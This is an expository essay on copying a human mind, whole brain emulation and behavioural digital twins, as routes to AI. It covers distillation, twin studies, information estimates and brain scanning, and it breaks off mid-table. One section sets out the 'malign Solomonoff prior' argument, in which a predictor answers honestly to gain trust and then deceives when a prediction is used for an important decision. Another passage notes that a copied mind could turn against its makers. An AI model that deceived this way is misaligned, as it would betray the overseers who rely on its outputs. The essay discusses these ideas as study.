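# Copying a human mind into software as a template for AI, and what it presupposes

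## What it would mean to copy a mind and design AI from it

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would reproduce the working of a particular brain in software. In science fiction it is known as mind uploading and is usually a way to outlive the body. Some researchers also see it as a possible route to artificial intelligence (AI). They would copy or model one person's thinking, run the result as a program, and then study it, alter it or use it to design something else. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal.

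Suppose a company wants a program that attacks problems the way Ruth Hallam, an imaginary number theorist, does. The company could gather her papers, notebooks and letters, record her at the blackboard for some years, and fit a program to the record. That program would be a behavioural model, a model of one person fitted to what that person says, writes or does. Or the company could wait for her death, preserve her brain, image it in very thin slices and build a program from the images. That program would be an emulation if it worked. A researcher is a natural choice of person to copy. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, concluded that the first person uploaded must have good judgement and leadership and also be a competent researcher in a field of interest.

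The things to copy are cells and their connections. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when the input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. A synapse is the junction at which one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. A spike arriving at a strong synapse pushes the receiving neuron much closer to producing a spike of its own than one arriving at a weak synapse. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

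Both the map and the strengths change over time. Learning rules determine how activity, chemistry and time change a brain's synapses and neurons. A simple one strengthens a synapse whenever the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Neuroscientists usually think that what Hallam knows about prime numbers lies mostly in her pattern of connections and strengths, while her ability to master a new technique next year depends on the learning rules. A program that had the pattern without the rules could respond but not learn.

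### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the term to brains. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of description. They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its input and O(t) its output:

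$$x(t+1)=f(I,x(t)),\qquad O(t)=g(x(t))$$

The model has its own state X(t) and its own update rule F. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Telling whether a model emulates the brain or only simulates it therefore requires examining F as well as the outputs.

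Taken strictly, the definition excludes brains, because no model would track Hallam's brain for long. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which two runs that start from almost identical states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the softer standard that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. An emulated Hallam need not write the same proof as the living Hallam, who would not have written it either if the noise had been slightly different.

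Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and tie it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail", since a program can reproduce causes at one level and ignore them at another. A program that treats each neuron as a unit with a firing threshold might reproduce the signals between Hallam's cells but leave out the chemistry inside them. The report also proposes minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, grading it on connectivity, cell types, plasticity and several other dimensions. A model can meet the minimum and still be a poor likeness. To count as "whole brain", it must include at least 90% of the neurons in its target.

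New problems reveal the difference between the two kinds of model. A simulation can match everything in the record and still go wrong beyond it, as when a language model trained on a diary invents a childhood memory to fill a gap. A starker example is a program that Turing (1950) describes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. It ran on the Manchester computer, used only 1,000 units of storage, and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to an untried number. Hallam is surely easier to predict, because Turing was free to choose rules that left no visible pattern, and Hallam's colleagues presumably guess her next move fairly often. But his example shows that a long record of behaviour need not reveal the rule behind it.

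### Distillation when the teacher is a person

Distillation is a well-developed machine learning method for copying a system's behaviour without copying what causes it. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs rather than a particular set of internal numbers, which would let the same knowledge move into a network of a different shape.

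The teacher's probabilities carry it across. A network that classifies pictures computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so small probabilities have more influence on training. A teacher that is nearly certain a picture shows a BMW still gives "garbage truck" a probability many times higher than "carrot", and the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain that information. Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the distillation data. After one correction to the student's built-in bias against that digit,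 it identified 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though its training had included none.

For language models, Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, write a teacher-student objective that, in lighter notation, comes to this (N is the length of the text):

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\theta)=\underset{x,\;y\sim p}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(c_t),\,\pi^*(c_t)\big)$$

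Here x is a prompt and y is a completion made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context for token t, c_t, is the prompt and the completion so far. The teacher is π\*, and the student is π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ. The completions come from p, which can be the teacher or the student. At each token, ℓ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. One common choice is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens j of π\*(j) log[π\*(j)/π_θ(j)]. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions.

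Now put Hallam in the teacher's place. π\* becomes the distribution over what she might write next, and nobody can read it off. She writes one continuation, and the ones she nearly wrote leave no record. Training can go ahead all the same, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi^*}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big]=H(\pi^*)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

We can estimate the cross-entropy on the left side using only samples of her writing. H(π\*) is the entropy of that writing, roughly its unpredictability. It does not depend on θ, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the forward divergence, even though π\* is unknown. Language models train on human text in the same way, and the writers act as what Zucchet and Linderman call an implicit teacher.

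Hallam's text gives the student less to learn from than a machine teacher would. Each position in the text supplies one word, whereas a machine teacher would supply a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and Hallam has written a limited amount. The reverse divergence can't be used because it requires her probabilities. Having the teacher score every token of the student's drafts is also impossible unless Hallam is willing to do it herself. A student that cannot fully match Hallam will also be vaguer than she is, and will give some probability to sentences she would never write. This follows from a proof by Zucchet and Linderman that, when a student with the usual output layer is at an optimum of the forward divergence, its average entropy on the training data equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining divergence. They checked the cross-entropy form of this result on the OLMo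 2 family of language models, and it held closely.

Some distillation methods also align the student's inner layers with the teacher's. Doing this with a human teacher would require recordings of her brain. *WBE and DRL*, an essay on approaches between deep learning and whole brain emulation, describes research that uses brain scans, scalp recordings and eye movements as extra training data in roughly this way. Such a student would still not be an emulation, because matching coarse recordings of brain activity does not reproduce the processes that cause it. An emulation of Hallam would be a much better teacher than Hallam, because an engineer could restart it from the same saved state a thousand times and count how often it gave each answer.

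### Three aims that writers often merge

The company might want a running copy of Hallam in particular, with her memories, skill and habits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this individual brain emulation. To meet their criterion, the program's activity must be more similar to that of the original brain than to that of any other brain, and the program must retain most of the person's memories and skills.

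Or the company might be content with a generic human-like mind. This is called species generic emulation, and it requires the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity, but not any particular person's memories. Builders could pool measurements from many brains and would not need Hallam.

Using the brain as a template for a different machine is much less exacting than copying a mind. A designer can take parts, principles or a starting point from it, and a single circuit might be enough, even one from a rat. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that engineering based on partial results would be useful in pattern recognition and AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to the research on the ground that partial progress would probably advance AI before anyone had a working emulation.

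Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the ability to copy a mind is logically separate from an understanding of its principles. One can know how a piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. They grant that builders would need some understanding of function to decide which data matter and to test the result. But a team could get every component right and still not understand how the components produce intelligence. An emulated Hallam might prove theorems while her makers had no idea how she did it, and a designer who wanted a different machine would still have to do most of the design work.

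### From Turing's child machine to the roadmap

The choice between building an adult mind and growing one goes back at least to Turing. He thought writing an adult mind by hand would be slow. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of it. Since an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with an intelligent judge in place of natural selection.

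His options did not include scanning a brain. Scanning an adult brain would bypass both the programming and the schooling, because the scan would capture the results of education as well as the brain's mechanism. Sandberg and Bostrom turned this idea into an engineering plan in a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007: scan a brain, interpret the scan as a software model, and run the model on a large enough computer. They thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas in AI there was no clear way to measure how far away success was.

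*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), a chapter excerpted from a 2010 essay, describes how people who hoped to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems might scan their brains, load the result into a computer and then enhance it. It also lists reconstruction from records as a method, which is what the company would attempt if it only observed Hallam.

Rapid progress in AI had become the reason for renewed interest in emulation by the time of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The organisers presented emulation as a way to get software intelligence that is aligned with humans simply because it derives from human brains. But human origin alone does not rule out a copy turning against its makers. Feygin and colleagues think this could happen, so they devote much of their paper to the donor's personality and values.

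### What the proposal assumes about minds

An emulation is possible only if the brain's relevant processes are computable. Sandberg and Bostrom require either that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute brain activity, or that the parts it cannot compute make no functional difference to behaviour. Chalmers sets the same condition, since if no program could compute a neuron's response to its inputs, no program could be a functional duplicate of the brain. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) describes emulation as a serious contender among the strategies for human-level AI, and says it requires that finitely many functionally relevant features and processes be enough to describe all of human behaviour.

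A model of every molecule in the brain could be computable in principle and still be impractical to run. The brain must therefore also have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail coarser than atoms, a summary can stand in for the finer events. For example, one can predict what a computer program will do from its bits without following the electric currents. This doesn't work for turbulent fluids, whose large-scale motion nobody can predict without simulating the small scale as well.

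Whether brains have it at a convenient level is an open empirical question. Stimulating individual neurons can influence a sensory decision, so small disturbances do sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This suggests that a model should include individual neurons, but it is little evidence about whether the model also needs the molecules inside them. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put the right level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals within cells. Sandberg and Bostrom add that scientists must understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them, and that a practical computer must be able to run the whole model. A behavioural model of Hallam avoids most of these conditions because it requires only that her output be regular enough for a program to predict.

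Whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person are separate questions. Functionalists hold that causal organisation determines consciousness, so a good enough copy would be conscious. Biological theorists deny that any nonbiological system could be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism but is unsure whether someone whose brain the scan destroys survives as the copy. The company can leave both questions open, because a proof is valid whether or not the program that found it is conscious or is Hallam. Consciousness would still affect how the company may treat the program. Kent thinks that a program without consciousness would presumably have no ethical weight.

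### Two senses of "advanced starting point"

Copying a human mind is commonly seen as starting from a very advanced position. "Advanced" can refer to the technology needed to make the copy. Builders would have to image a whole human brain in enough detail to capture what matters, turn the images into a model, and run it. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls doing this at human scale within our lifetimes "a monumental task".

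The phrase can also refer to the abilities the copy starts with. Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation would have the original's memories, experience, personality and values up to the moment of the procedure. An emulated Hallam would be a working number theorist from the start, whereas Turing's child machine would begin with almost no knowledge.

A project can require advanced technology without producing something with advanced abilities, or the reverse. Emulating a newborn's brain would take nearly all the technology that emulating Hallam's would, but the emulation would start with an infant's abilities. A behavioural model of Hallam needs no brain scan, and engineers could attempt one with existing tools. It might sound like an adult mathematician from the start, though how much of her mathematics it could do is harder to say.

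## Modelling a person from words, actions and brain signals

The cheapest way to copy Ruth Hallam is to build a behavioural model, which uses no data from her brain. The company gives a language model the record of her work, perhaps with a few days of interviews. It can do this by prompting, which includes the record in the model's input without changing the model, or by fine-tuning, which uses the record to adjust the model's parameters. Social scientists and market researchers call the result a digital twin if it is meant to answer as one real person would.

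To test whether the twin resembles Hallam, the company must withhold part of the record, ask the twin the questions she answered there, and compare the answers. The score means little on its own. A language model given no information about Hallam will match her answers quite often, because people agree about many things, and one given only her age, nationality and profession will probably match them a little more often. Hallam won't match her own answers perfectly either if the company asks her again two weeks later. A good twin should clearly beat the generic models and match her original answers almost as often as she does when asked again.

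### Tests of digital twins

In an early test of this kind in 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues did not release the data, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

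Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for the same purpose. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They also took part in classic experiments on biased judgement and said which of 40 products they would buy at a given price. The researchers withheld the experiments and the purchases, then prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with everything else. They scored each numerical answer by its distance from the real one:

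$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{|\text{twin's answer}-\text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, random guesses scored 59.2%, and the participants scored 81.7% when they repeated the tasks. Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives a relative accuracy of 88%, but this overstates how closely the twins match people, because guessing would score 72% on the same measure. It is fairer to say that the twins closed only about 56% of the distance between guessing and people's own consistency. Fine-tuning did not improve the twins' accuracy, which was 69.6% with it.

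That study had no comparison with a generic model, and GPT-4.1 mini's training data very likely included descriptions of the classic experiments. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They recruited 1,784 of the same people for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They gave each twin, now running on the larger GPT-4.1, the same questions and its person's full record from the earlier dataset, about 128,000 characters. For comparison, they also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

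| What the model had about the person | Mean accuracy | Mean correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of the demographic facts alone raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. It is also easy to get a high accuracy score. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 without any information about them.

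Correlation is more informative here because it measures whether the twins' answers put people in the right order on each question. Suppose two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while a model with the full records might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second model's answers reflect the difference between the two people. The full records did improve this ordering, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

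Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by knowing which questions most people answer yes to. The company wants to know what distinguishes Hallam from other mathematicians, so the correlation across people is closer to what it needs.

A better language model did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier dataset. The highest correlation was 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the record ten times its length, which suggests the models made little use of the extra detail.

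### Why the twins resembled types more than people

One can think of the language model as starting with a prior, a set of expectations about how anyone would answer, and updating it with the personal record. In these studies the update was too small. Peng and colleagues measured the average distance between sets of answers, with every scale running from 0 to 1. The answers of the full-record twins were 0.252 away from those of the people they were copying, 0.175 from those of the model given no personal information, and 0.132 from those of the model given demographic facts. On average, then, the twins were closer to a demographic stereotype of the person than to the person. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

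This is a serious problem for the company, which chose Hallam because she isn't typical. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a professor's twin may be more accurate than most. But it could be right about most of her opinions and still miss the unusual judgement that makes her worth copying.

The twins also had knowledge that the people they modelled lacked. One of the classic experiments asks people to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations after showing them a high or low number, which normally pulls their estimates towards it. Toubia and colleagues found that 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another task, about 30% of the human participants chose the best strategy for predicting uncertain outcomes, compared with all of the twins. A twin of Hallam would likewise have been trained on theorems she has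 never seen. The company might welcome the extra knowledge, but it would struggle to tell whether a good proof came from Hallam's way of working or from the language model's training.

Familiar experiments can conceal this. A default effect is the tendency to stay with whichever option was preselected. Peng and colleagues found a strong default effect in the twins with a well-known version of the experiment, but none with a new one. The twins may have been repeating a published result. For the same reason, testing a twin of Hallam on problems from her published papers would prove very little. The company would learn more from problems she solved privately after the language model's training ended.

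Some systems model people in general rather than trying to copy an individual. One is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, using large datasets that do not follow individuals across many studies. When Peng and colleagues added individual records to Centaur, they got worse results than with GPT. They suggest several possible reasons, including limitations of the underlying Llama model, how they formatted the questions, and the difference between those questions and Centaur's training data. The result is therefore weak evidence against Centaur as a model of average behaviour, but it does show that training on human choices doesn't automatically make a system better at copying one person.

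These experiments measured attitudes, preferences and performance on short reasoning tasks. None tested whether a twin can do its person's job, and none involved proving theorems. A language model may be able to do good mathematics without any data from Hallam, so the twin's success at mathematics would not show that the company had copied her. The company would need to see the twin choose the approaches that Hallam chooses and other number theorists don't.

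### The information in a lifetime of behaviour

Five hundred survey answers contain very little information. If each question had five options, the answers would contain at most 500 × log₂5, or about 1,160 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Twins may do badly because they get so little data. How much could a record contain if the company had observed Hallam for her whole adult life?

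A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and a character of English carries roughly one bit once we discount whatever the preceding text makes predictable. That gives 10 bits a second. Speech may carry more, and for much of the day she does nothing so informative, so 10 is a reasonable round number. Over 50 years, with 16 waking hours a day, the total is

$$10\times 16\times 3600\times 365\times 50\approx 1.05\times 10^{10}\ \text{bits}.$$

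For comparison, her brain has perhaps 170 trillion synapses, though estimates vary. Five bits per synapse would be enough to record one of 32 strengths, for a total of 8.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. A fuller description might take 100 bits per synapse. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so identifying the neurons on both sides of a synapse takes about 74, which leaves 26 for its strength and type. The total would then be 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits.

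The synapses therefore contain between 80,000 and 1.6 million times as much information as the behaviour. A perfect fifty-year record of Hallam's behaviour would provide one bit for every 16,000 synapses. A record of N bits can distinguish at most 2ᴺ possibilities, so an enormous number of different brains would fit hers equally well, and no method of analysis could work out her individual synapses from her behaviour alone.

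But the company only needs a program that responds as Hallam would, and many of those different brains may do that. Some synapses could change strength with no visible effect, and some differences in wiring are probably accidents of development. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation already allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise. If most of the 10¹⁴ or more bits make no difference to what Hallam does, then comparing them with the record exaggerates the difficulty, but nobody knows what fraction does make a difference.

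Data from other people reduce the requirement further. The language model has already learned English from other writers, as well as facts such as that 7 is prime, so the company does not have to learn these things from Hallam's letters and notebooks. The record must supply only the difference between Hallam and the person the model would otherwise expect. The inherited part of that difference takes relatively little information to describe. Her genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so the inherited plan of her brain takes at most about 6 billion bits, almost all of which she shares with everybody else. The remaining differences come from experience and chance, and only some of them affect her mathematics.

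Most of a fifty-year record is repetitive, but in an interview the company can choose questions on which plausible models of Hallam make different predictions. In the ideal case, each yes-or-no answer would eliminate half of the candidate models, and thirty answers would pick out one from a billion. This only works if the company starts with good candidates, and the twin studies suggest that current language models don't provide them. The prior means the company doesn't have to learn everything about Hallam, but it also makes the twin more like the average person.

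Some facts about a person can't be inferred from knowledge of other people. Zanichelli and colleagues call a diary an information bottleneck because it contains far less than one would need to determine the state of the writer's brain. In their example, a language model invents a childhood memory missing from the diary. The invention would probably be plausible, because it would draw on what such memories are usually like in other childhoods. A working emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain or report that there wasn't one.

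Hallam's mathematics probably depends on many memories of this sort. Over thirty years she has abandoned hundreds of approaches without writing down why, and her sense that an argument "won't go through" may come from those failures. The company can ask her to explain a failure and add her answer to the record, but only if she or her notebooks mention it. If neither does, a twin might still give a confident reason for rejecting the approach, and the company couldn't easily tell that the reason wasn't hers.

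### Defining a person as a short program

With unlimited computing power, the company might try to define Hallam as the simplest program that explains all the observations anyone has made of her. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which proposes a way to specify an AI's goal. He thought theProposal gave the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the control of AI.

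The proposal defines the AI's goal through a hypothetical process, which avoids writing human values down directly. The process uses a mathematical description of one person's brain and an imaginary computer with no limits on speed or memory, called H and T in the discussion under the forum post *Formalizing value extrapolation*. The AI's goal depends on what H would eventually decide if H could use T for as long as necessary. The AI would only have to reason about how this process would probably turn out, not run it. The proposal specifies H by an exhaustive search for a model that explains a body of neuroimaging data from the person.

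Such a search needs a rule for choosing among the many programs that fit the data. The standard idealised rule is the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. It gives a string of data x the probability

$$P(x)\propto\sum_{p\,:\,p\text{ outputs }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. The running time does not matter at all, so a short program that takes a trillion years counts for more than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

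In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) considers several programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning until the person appears. Xu thinks the third might be the shortest, even though it simulates the most. It needs only the laws of physics, the universe's initial state, and instructions for finding the person's keyboard, though those instructions could be very complicated. The first has to include a description of the person's brain, which might take 10¹⁴ bits or more.

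*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already raised this problem. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best short account of a person's behaviour may be a description of the universe, and finding it would teach us nothing about the person in particular. If physics is partly random, that description would also have to specify the outcomes of many chance events, and it might no longer be the best short account.

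A program that simulated the universe would be useless to the company even if its predictions were perfect, because the company wants to give Hallam's copy a new problem and the program has no input for one. It produces only what the real Hallam types in the real course of history. To get a separate, usable Hallam, someone would still have to find her brain in the simulation and work out how to isolate it.

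Xu's fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate ours, and outputs their prediction of what the person will type. If their universe has simpler laws than ours, this program could be shorter than any of the others. The inhabitants might then predict accurately for a long time to gain weight in the Solomonoff prior, and change their answers when someone was about to use a prediction for an important decision. Xu's very speculative guess, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules, is that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe containing such beings. Identifying an important decision made with the prior might take about a million bytes of information, though this figure is also very speculative.

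One objection is that a program which predicts honestly and later cheats must be longer than one which only predicts honestly. Xu replies that the cheating doesn't have to be written into the program, because the beings inside it would think of it themselves. Another objection is that nothing can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore couldn't literally use the prior or simulate anyone who did, although the argument often has them looking for universes where people use it. Opinion among people who follow the debate is still changing. Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument because a sound reasoner should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, so doing so wouldn't really be a vulnerability. He describes partly changing his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's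 malign prior argument* (2025).

No company could carry out this search, so it need not worry about hostile simulators. The simpler and more relevant problem is that a rule that rewards short descriptions and accurate predictions of a record might not select a model of the person. The twin studies contain a mild version of this failure. "A typical number theorist, with a few corrections" is a short description that predicts much of what Hallam says, but it would go wrong on the problems for which the company wanted her.

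One remedy is to search only among programs that have the structure of a brain. The company would then need to know a good deal about that structure, which removes much of the appeal of working from behaviour. Defining the right program would also not be enough, because a definition can pick out a person without helping an AI learn about them. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagines replacing the neuroimaging data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition could first search for the data that match the hash and then for the model that explains the data. With a long enough hash it would still pick out the same person, yet an AI could learn nothing about that person from it. One reply was that the AI could learn about people in other ways, such as by asking them. That may be true, but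 the AI would then get its useful knowledge from people's answers rather than from the definition.

### Brain signals as extra training data

Recording Hallam's brain activity while she works is an option between observing behaviour and scanning a preserved brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Eye tracking records where a person looks, which is strictly behaviour, but people rarely notice or describe it.

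Brain scans are attractive because they produce so much data. An fMRI scanner might measure 200,000 small volumes of the brain every two seconds. If each measurement gave one useful bit, the scanner would collect 100,000 bits a second, and in about 29 hours it would have as many bits as fifty years of behaviour. The real yield is far smaller, because neighbouring volumes give nearly the same readings, and the heartbeat and small head movements add noise. Each measurement also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so no amount of scanning would reveal the synapses, and recording neurons one at a time requires surgery. Scans can still provide rough extra evidence of what a program should be doing internally.

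*WBE and DRL*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, proposes using these signals to train ordinary neural networks. In the simplest version, a network learns its task and is also penalised when its internal activity differs from the brain's:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{error on the task}+\lambda\times\text{mismatch with the brain recordings}$$

The number λ sets how much the recordings count. For image recognition, the recordings could show which pictures a human brain treats as similar. If two pictures produce nearly the same brain activity, training would penalize the network for representing them very differently. These recordings contain much more information than an ordinary label such as "cat". A network that learns to drive could similarly use eye-tracking data to identify which parts of the road human drivers watch.

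Gwern is more interested in what brains have in common than in any individual. He suggests showing the same images to many people while recording their brains. A network would adjust slightly to match one person's recordings, then move on to the next person's. After enough people, it might reach a starting point from which it could adapt quickly to any new brain. Ideally, it would also pick up some of the human ability to learn from few examples. The network would not be a model of Hallam, though someone could later adapt it to her using a recording of her.

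*WBE and DRL* collects results up to 2019, including experiments on shortening sentences, classifying images and representing music. Gwern was surprised that EEG signals could improve a computer's handling of pictures or music at all, but conceded that these methods did not necessarily hold the record on any task, and that a simpler approach with a much larger amount of ordinary data would usually work as well. Later large language models have mostly borne this out, since they became capable through text, computation and human feedback, with no known use of brain recordings.

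Small gains are also hard to interpret, since adding almost any second task can change how a network learns. A convincing experiment would compare the real recordings with shuffled ones, which have the same statistical properties but no longer match the right pictures or sentences. It would also compare them with the person's ordinary answers to the same material. If a person's ratings of a hundred sentences help a model as much as brain scans for the same sentences do, the more expensive scans offer no advantage.

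For the company, eye tracking is probably the most practical of these signals. It could show which line of a failed proof Hallam keeps returning to, even when she can't say why. The company could then ask her about that line and record her answer along with the eye movements. Over a few years, this would capture some of the working habits that don't appear in her papers. Where the record has gaps, the twin would still do what the language model predicts a mathematician would do.

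## Scanning the wiring of a whole brain

Hallam's notebooks may not mention the approaches she abandoned, but if she still remembers them, they must have changed her brain. A detailed enough scan could capture that change without anyone asking her. The methods that can show every synapse in a sizeable piece of brain work on dead tissue, and nearly all of them destroy it, so the company would have to wait until she died and would get only one attempt.

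The scan has to be very fine because parts of a neuron are very thin. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) wide, but the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nm across. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing these axons requires voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nm on each side. At 20 nm, a human brain contains 1.5 × 10²⁰ (150 billion billion) voxels.

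### Preserving the brain

Brain cells start to break down once their blood supply stops, so the first job is to fix them in place. Researchers pump a chemical fixative through a laboratory animal's blood vessels as it dies, but the company couldn't legally begin until a doctor had pronounced Hallam dead. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) count conditions as ideal if a waiting team starts immediately, usually within ten minutes of the heart stopping.

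They also asked 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival about a brain that was cooled quickly but not fixed. When would it become impossible, even with advanced future technology, to trace at least 95% of its synapses to their neurons? Most thought the odds of this would reach 50% somewhere between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest. These are guesses, and probably more optimistic than other scientists' would be, but even many people in the field think a delay of a day could ruin the scan.

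Fixation stops all activity in the brain and lets the electrical and chemical gradients across cell membranes run down, so whatever Hallam was thinking at the end would be lost. According to *Structural brain preservation*, short-term memory probably depends on such short-lived states, and there may currently be no way to save it. Long-term memory is more durable, since surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient's long-term memories and personality largely survive.

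Cooling could also mislead the company. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites a finding that dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which neurons receive many of their signals, disappeared from mature neurons in the cold and reappeared in the same places when the tissue warmed up. If Hallam's brain was cold for hours before the fixative reached it, the scan might miss connections that would have come back.

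### Slicing the tissue or swelling it

Electron microscopy produced nearly all existing synapse-level maps. In one common method, technicians soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal, which sticks to cell membranes and makes them stand out. They then cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nm thick and image each slice with a beam of electrons. In another method, they image the surface of the block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. Even a fly's brain, about 0.04 mm³ in volume, took roughly 7,062 slices in a project that VentureBeat described.

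The images show the outline of every cell, many of the structures inside cells, and the synapses between them, but very little chemistry. An electron microscope can't generally identify which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels line a membrane, and these help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Gap junctions, which connect cells electrically, are hard to find because they are only about 2 nm wide. Slicing also loses tissue, and one missing slice can interrupt the tracing of every thin fibre that passed through it.

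Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show details that would otherwise require an electron microscope. Ordinary light microscopes blur together points closer than about 250 nm. In 2015 Chen and colleagues got around this limit by embedding tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue expands sixteenfold in each direction, two points 16 nm apart end up about 250 nm apart, and a light microscope can just distinguish them.

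The most relevant demonstration so far is LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They traced neurons in samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects do. They also used antibodies to label particular proteins in the same tissue, which let them distinguish excitatory synapses, which push the receiving cell towards firing, from inhibitory ones, which hold it back. They could also identify some gap junctions from the labels.

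| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
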